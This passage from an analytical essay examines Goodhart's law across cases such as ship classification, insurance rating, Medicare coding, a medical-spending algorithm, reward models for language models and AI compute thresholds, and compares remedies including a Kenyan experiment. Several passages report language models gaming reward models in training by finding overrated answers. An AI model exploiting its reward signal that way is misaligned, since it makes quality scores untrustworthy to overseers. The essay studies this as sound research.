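The EU's law is closer to this design than California's. Crossing 10^25 operations leads to testing, the developer can dispute the classification, and the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold if it looks dangerous. A home insurer that looked only at the age of roofs had no such way to find a new roof that leaked. California's threshold leads mostly to published explanations, which outside experts can criticise but which need not include an independent test. That may change, since the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s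 nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight on 18 November.

Even if a training-compute threshold is a good filter, regulators still need to check the models below it. They could examine a random sample each year to estimate how many dangerous models the threshold misses and decide when to lower it. They could also re-examine a model if its developer later trains it further or lets it use far more computation on each answer.

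## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The eight proxies caused trouble for different reasons.

| True variable (T) | Proxy (P) | Type of proxy | What broke the link | Gaming | Remedy tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness of a ship's hull | Age and place of build | Predictor | Builders could save on strength without losing the class | No falsification | Surveys |
| A driver's expected claims | Sex | Predictor | Nothing, but much of the link came from distance driven | No | A ban; recording devices |
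| A customer's expected claims | Credit history | Predictor | Nothing, as far as anyone knows | Little | Bans in some states; tests for racial bias |
| Cost of a member's care | Diagnosis codes | Predictor | Insurers recorded more codes | Yes | A uniform cut; new weights; audits |
| Medical need | Future spending | Outcome | Unequal access to care, from the start | No | Predicting illness as well as cost |
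| Risk of death | Extra heartbeats | Outcome | The drugs also did harm in another way | No | A trial that counted deaths |
| Quality of an answer | Reward model's score | Outcome | The search for high scores found overrated answers | By some models in training | Limits on optimisation; more human judgements |
| Danger of an AI model | Training compute | Predictor | Training became more efficient | Little known | Power to classify models below the threshold |

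Medicare Advantage is the only case with clear large-scale gaming. Sex and credit history continued to predict claims, and most objections to their use were about fairness. Strathern's version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, therefore describes only some of these cases.

### Four Goodhart effects

In 2017 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms, and he and Manheim later defined each one and gave it a simple model. They say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. Optimisation can mean picking cases where the proxy is high or acting to raise the proxy.

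Every imperfect proxy has a regressional effect, which comes from noise. If the proxy P equals the target T plus noise, a rule that picks cases with high P tends to pick cases where the noise is high, so their T is on average lower than their P.

An extremal effect occurs when optimisation reaches values of P far outside the range in which people learned how P relates to T. The relation they estimated may have been too simple. Suppose the true relation is T = P − 0.05P² and all the data lie between P = 0 and P = 4. The curve is almost straight there, and a line joining its ends has a slope of 0.8. At P = 20 that line predicts T = 16, but the true value is 0. The process linking P and T may also change at some point. For example, a wind gauge can read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so a reading near its maximum may go with far more damage than lower readings would suggest.

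A causal effect occurs when the regulator's own intervention weakens the link between two measures. Suppose students' scores on two tests are correlated partly because some students are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains the whole class in test-taking, a score on one test will predict the other less well. A teacher who rewrites the grades breaks the link more directly.

An adversarial effect comes from somebody with different goals. The usual example is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story from colonial India, where the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Adversarial effects can also happen without a reward. If an employer hires by exam score, a political group that coaches only its own members will get more of them hired.

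A home insurer that prefers young roofs could run into all four problems. Some young roofs will leak anyway, since age only roughly predicts condition (regressional). The newest roofs have not been through a winter, so their faults have yet to show (extremal). If the insurer pays for new roofs on houses whose leaks come from blocked gutters, the leaks will continue (causal). Some owners will lie about the year their roof was installed (adversarial).

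### Where the scheme fits and where it strains

Regressional errors occur in every case. A driver's sex is the plainest example, since a man who hardly drives pays for men who drive a lot. The fall in answer quality under heavy optimisation is mainly extremal. The heart drug trial shows a causal effect, because doctors lowered P directly. Diagnosis codes show an adversarial effect, because government payments gave insurers a reason to add codes. Several effects can also occur together. In Goodhart's original case, the Bank of England changed the regime and the commercial banks then responded.

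The shipbuilders fit the definition of an adversarial effect, because they wanted sales and the underwriters wanted sound ships, but the shipbuilders falsified nothing. The heart drugs fit the scheme imperfectly for a different reason. Their other effects caused the extra deaths, which the collapse of a correlation doesn't explain.

Medical spending doesn't fit the scheme at all, because it was a biased measure from the start and its relationship to T didn't collapse. The closest category is what Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored additional cause, where P depends on both T and something else, in this case access to care. They treat this mainly as extra noise. But such noise would hurt Black and white patients equally, whereas unequal access hurt Black patients more.

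Training compute belongs in another category, which one could call drift, because better training methods would have weakened the link between compute and danger even if no legislature had set a threshold.

"Collapse" is an odd word even for the regressional effect, because a higher P still means a higher expected T when the noise is bell-shaped. The correlation between P and T falls within the selected group because its members have similar scores.

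Only four of the eight cases (ships, diagnosis codes, heart drugs and reward scores) show a Goodhart effect beyond ordinary noise. In the other four, it makes little sense to look for the moment when the measure went bad. *Building less-flawed metrics* gives a more basic cause of failure, which is choosing a measure because the data are easy to get. For example, the inventor of the h-index, a score for scientists, recommended it partly because anyone could look it up in a citation database. Higgins, Gillett and colleagues (2024) describe a trade-off between how legible a proxy is and how faithfully it represents the goal, and medical spending was very legible but not very faithful.

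### Proxy failure in cities, brains and embryos

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) propose a single mechanism behind many such failures. A regulator has a goal and rewards or selects agents by a proxy for it. This creates pressure towards failure when the proxy has consequences for the agents and some ways of raising it serve the goal less well than others.

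Their opening example is Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared plague paid for dead rats and later for rats' tails. Residents cut off tails and let the rats go, and some bred rats for the money. When the programme ended, the breeders released their rats, and the city had more than ever.

All of this can happen without anyone intending it. John and colleagues describe dopamine as one of the brain's proxies for value, and addictive drugs raise dopamine directly. In early pregnancy, a mother's body once relied on a hormone as a sign that the embryo was viable. Embryos evolved to produce a similar hormone, which improved their chances of survival. Over many generations, embryos came to produce enormous amounts of it, and mothers' bodies came to require that much. A language model in training may likewise come to exploit a reward model's errors without planning to.

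John and colleagues call this kind of race between agent and regulator a proxy treadmill. It also happens in Medicare Advantage, where insurers add codes and the government responds by revising its rules, which become more complicated with each round.

Pressure does not always lead to failure. John and colleagues argue that a regulator keeps its proxies under control when it faces pressure itself. A company whose sales staff make many useless phone calls will lose money, so its managers have a reason to stop counting calls. The ship registers fit this idea, since they returned to surveys when they were close to bankruptcy, although this took 36 years. Medicare has no competitor that could drive it out of business, and its overpayments have lasted.

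Medical spending again falls outside the account, because no patient spent more in order to get a nurse. Kapeller, Pühringer and colleagues (2024) find the idea of proxy failure useful as long as it doesn't hide the other harm that proxies cause. John and colleagues also admit that nobody has rigorously tested their hypothesis that failure is more likely in more complex systems, and that they have no formal model that covers all their examples.

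### When pushing on a proxy still helps

It is surprisingly hard to build a simple model in which optimising a proxy does more harm than doing nothing. John Wentworth's essay *Constructing Goodhart* starts from a true variable plus random noise and points out that, under a wide range of assumptions, choosing a higher P still gives a higher T on average. (Heavy-tailed errors are an exception, as the work on reward models showed.)

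Wentworth thinks the harm usually comes from trade-offs. A Soviet nail factory that earns credit for the number of nails it makes can buy more machines, which does no damage, or use smaller moulds, which makes the nails useless. If the moulds were already absurdly large, smaller ones would improve both the number and the quality. But most factories have already made the changes that raise the number without making the nails worse, so any further gain requires smaller or weaker nails.

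This two-variable example adapts one from the discussion of the essay to the shipyards. Let a ship's value be x + y, where x ≥ 0 is its newness and y ≥ 0 is its strength, and suppose a yard's resources limit it to x² + y² ≤ 2. The best ship has x = 1 and y = 1, with a value of 2. The register rewards only newness, so the yard first uses any spare resources to raise x, then gives up strength to raise x further.

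| Starting newness and strength | Value at the start | Value when spare resources run out | Value at maximum newness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 1.60 | 1.97 | 1.41 |
| 1 and 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.41 |

Pursuing the proxy helps the worst yard, even when the yard pursues it as far as it can. It helps the middle yard at first but harms it later, and it harms the best yard from the start.

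In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth asks what goes wrong in such cases, starting from a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020). They show that if resources are limited and the proxy omits some features of the world, maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the optimiser could take resources from it to raise the proxy further.

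The theorem does not show that this is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell added a condition under which the loss can grow without limit, provided the omitted features can fall far enough. Neth objects that in practice they may be unable to fall that far. For example, a rule requiring every ship to have a strength of at least 0.8 would stop the middling yard at a value of 1.97. The condition also excludes any scale of value with a worst possible score, although proxies can do harm on such scales.

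Neth proposes two replacements. Under Minimal Balance, the best possible outcome includes more than the minimum of at least one omitted feature, so maximising the proxy can't produce the best outcome. This holds for all three yards. Under Actual Balance, some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and letting it fall to the minimum would leave things worse than they are now, whatever else improved. This holds for only the second and third yards, so only those two end up worse off than if the register had rewarded nothing.

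The difference affects the value of better measurement. Maximising newness loses 2 − 1.41 = 0.59 relative to the best possible ship, so the underwriters should be willing to pay up to that much per ship to measure strength as well. If they compared the result only with the first yard's old ships, they would see an improvement and might never look for the loss.

Neth's results concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm begins. In most of the eight cases, people stop well short of the limit because raising the proxy requires them to give something up. Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, simulates people who compete on a proxy but also care about the goal. The share of effort they put into the proxy settles at a level that depends on how informative the proxy is and how much they care about the goal. Braganza represents the proxy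 and the goal as directions separated by an angle, and effort devoted entirely to the proxy advances the goal by the cosine of that angle. At 120 degrees this effort does harm, but at 60 degrees it still does half as much good as effort devoted to the goal, so a proxy that everyone games can be better than none.

### Whether anyone can test the law

Goodhart's law is hard to refute as a general statement because it doesn't specify when a measure must fail or how much worse it must get. The version in terms of pressure is even harder to refute, because some constraint can always explain why a proxy keeps working. John and colleagues list two dozen examples, from body counts in the Vietnam War to peacocks' tails, but a list of failures cannot show how often proxies fail, especially since people seldom write articles about measures that have worked for 30 years.

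Braganza also points out that the easily quantified parts of a goal tend to go into the proxy, so the damage tends to occur in the parts that are hard to quantify. Much of the evidence therefore consists of interviews, surveys and editorials.

Researchers can test narrower claims. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve for the true score to part of their results, and it correctly predicted the rest. The heart trial could have shown that suppressing extra beats saved lives, and Geruso and Layton could have found no difference in coding between private plans and ordinary Medicare. In each case the researchers measured T, or something close to it, separately from the proxy P, and compared situations with more and less pressure on P. A fair test of the general law would do this for a random sample of new measures, chosen before anyone knew which would fail, but none of the works discussed here has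 done that.

### A field experiment in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) compared a rule designed to account for gaming with one that was not. Many Kenyan lenders decide whom to lend to based on how people use their phones. The researchers could not legally make loans, so they built an app that collected similar data from 1,557 people in Nairobi and paid them according to what it inferred about them.

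They first recorded how people used their phones without any incentive, then offered random payments for particular actions to learn how easily people could change each one. Texting was easy to change, as people sent about 25 more texts a week for every extra US cent per text. An extra cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people they called by only 0.5.

In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app predicted that they had a high income. Other challenges rewarded people for seeming intelligent or for being active phone users. The researchers randomly assigned people to a standard rule or a robust one, and showed some of them exactly how the rule worked.

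For income, the standard rule added 0.63 cents to the payment for each outgoing call and subtracted 0.40 cents for each outgoing text. The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls (0.54 cents) but cut the penalty for texts to 0.11 cents, because people can easily send fewer. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which are harder to change.

| Typical error in the payment, all three challenges | Standard rule | Robust rule |
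|---|---|---|
| Data from before any incentive | $3.70 | $3.75 |
| People did not know the rule | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| People knew the rule | $4.93 | $4.31 |

Revealing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Replacing a secret standard rule with a public robust one would raise error by only 8%. The robust rule's advantage comes partly from its lower error when secret, since revealing it raised its error by 13%. Among people who knew the rule, the robust version's error was 13% smaller than the standard version's, with almost no loss of accuracy before gaming.

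This is good evidence that the idea can work, but the most important comparison, between the two public rules, was small, with 252 and 216 person-weeks of data, or 91 and 74 for income alone. People who saw the standard income rule made about 12 more calls a week and sent 16 fewer texts, as expected, but both changes were within the margin of error. Phone use was also a very weak proxy for income, explaining only about 2% of the variation before anyone had a reason to game it. A lender with a better proxy and borrowers with years of experience might get quite different results.

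The method also requires an estimate of how easily people can change each input, and few lenders could run such an experiment. Björkegren and colleagues therefore asked 177 people, including researchers, local staff and online workers, to predict the results. The predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured difficulty of changing each input, though people generally expected gaming to be easier than it was.

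### Comparing the remedies

Measuring T directly on a random sample has the widest support. The heart trial did this by counting deaths, and Obermeyer and colleagues did it approximately by comparing scores with blood tests. It can reveal any kind of error, including errors nobody caused. The sample need not be large. If a proxy puts 10% of cases in the wrong class, a random sample of 400 will usually give an estimate between 7% and 13%, even if there are many millions of cases. Checking groups separately takes a sample of that size for each group.

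However, the check has to measure what the proxy stands for. Medicare's audits can detect false diagnosis codes, but not whether a member with an accurate code costs more to treat.

Combining several measures works if their errors differ. Suppose four proxies each have a correlation of 0.5 with T, and their errors are unrelated. Their average has a correlation of 0.76 with T. If half the variance of each error is shared, the correlation is only 0.59, and no number of extra proxies can raise it above 0.63. This is one reason combining similar reward models reduces over-optimisation but doesn't eliminate it. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives an example from schools. If reading and arithmetic each count for half of a school's score, science and art count for nothing, so adding even crude measures of them would help. But adding exams doesn't solve the problem of pupils who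 cheat in all of them.

Secrecy makes gaming harder, as the Kenyan results suggest. Björkegren and colleagues also cite a study from Colombia, where local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for social programmes. The manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget. Secret rules tend to leak, though, because people can work them out from who gets rewarded. Secrecy also stops honest people from learning how to improve and makes mistakes harder to challenge. Manheim suggests choosing some of the weights at random afterwards, which reduces the reward for gaming any one measure but can seem unfair. Randomly giving different groups different measures also shows which measure works best.

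People have less reason to game a measure when less depends on it. Campbell's comparison of the Chicago census with the city's vote counts fits this, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Manheim recommends using a measure as a minimum standard instead of something to maximise, but that can also go wrong. When regulators limited the hours that airline crews could work, airlines began scheduling crews as close to the limit as they could. The stakes can also rise after a measure is introduced. England introduced a phonics check to find children who needed help with reading, and it soon became a way to judge schools.

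Among these remedies, only rules designed to account for manipulation are supported by randomised evidence, which comes from Kenya. Medicare's new formula also supports them, on a much larger scale. These rules help only where people change their behaviour in response to them, so they would not have helped the sick patients whom the hospital's algorithm passed over.

A sensible order is therefore to measure T on a sample first, find out what kind of error the proxy makes, and then choose among the other remedies. When T takes years to appear, as with survival after cancer treatment, the regulator may have to act before the sample is complete. In that case, it helps to ask people how they would beat the rule before it takes effect, which Manheim calls pre-gaming.

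### Questions to ask of any proxy

- Has anyone compared the proxy with the true variable, or only with more data of the same kind? Forecasts of medical spending passed every test against medical bills.
- Will people use the proxy to choose cases or to change them? Extra heartbeats predicted death, but suppressing them with drugs did not prevent it.
- What can people neglect without losing their class? Shipbuilders could neglect strength.
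- Who supplies the measurement, and what do they gain from a higher one? Medicare's insurers supply the codes that set their own payments.
- If the proxy is removed, will other inputs take over its work? Occupation seems to have replaced some of the information in a driver's sex.
- Does anyone know why the proxy works? Without an explanation for the link between credit and claims, insurers can't tell when it might fail.
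- How hard will anyone search for high scores? A reward model that is right about 999 answers in 1,000 can still pick a bad one from 1,000.
- How quickly is the link changing, and who will notice? California's compute threshold missed some very capable models for months before outsiders found out.
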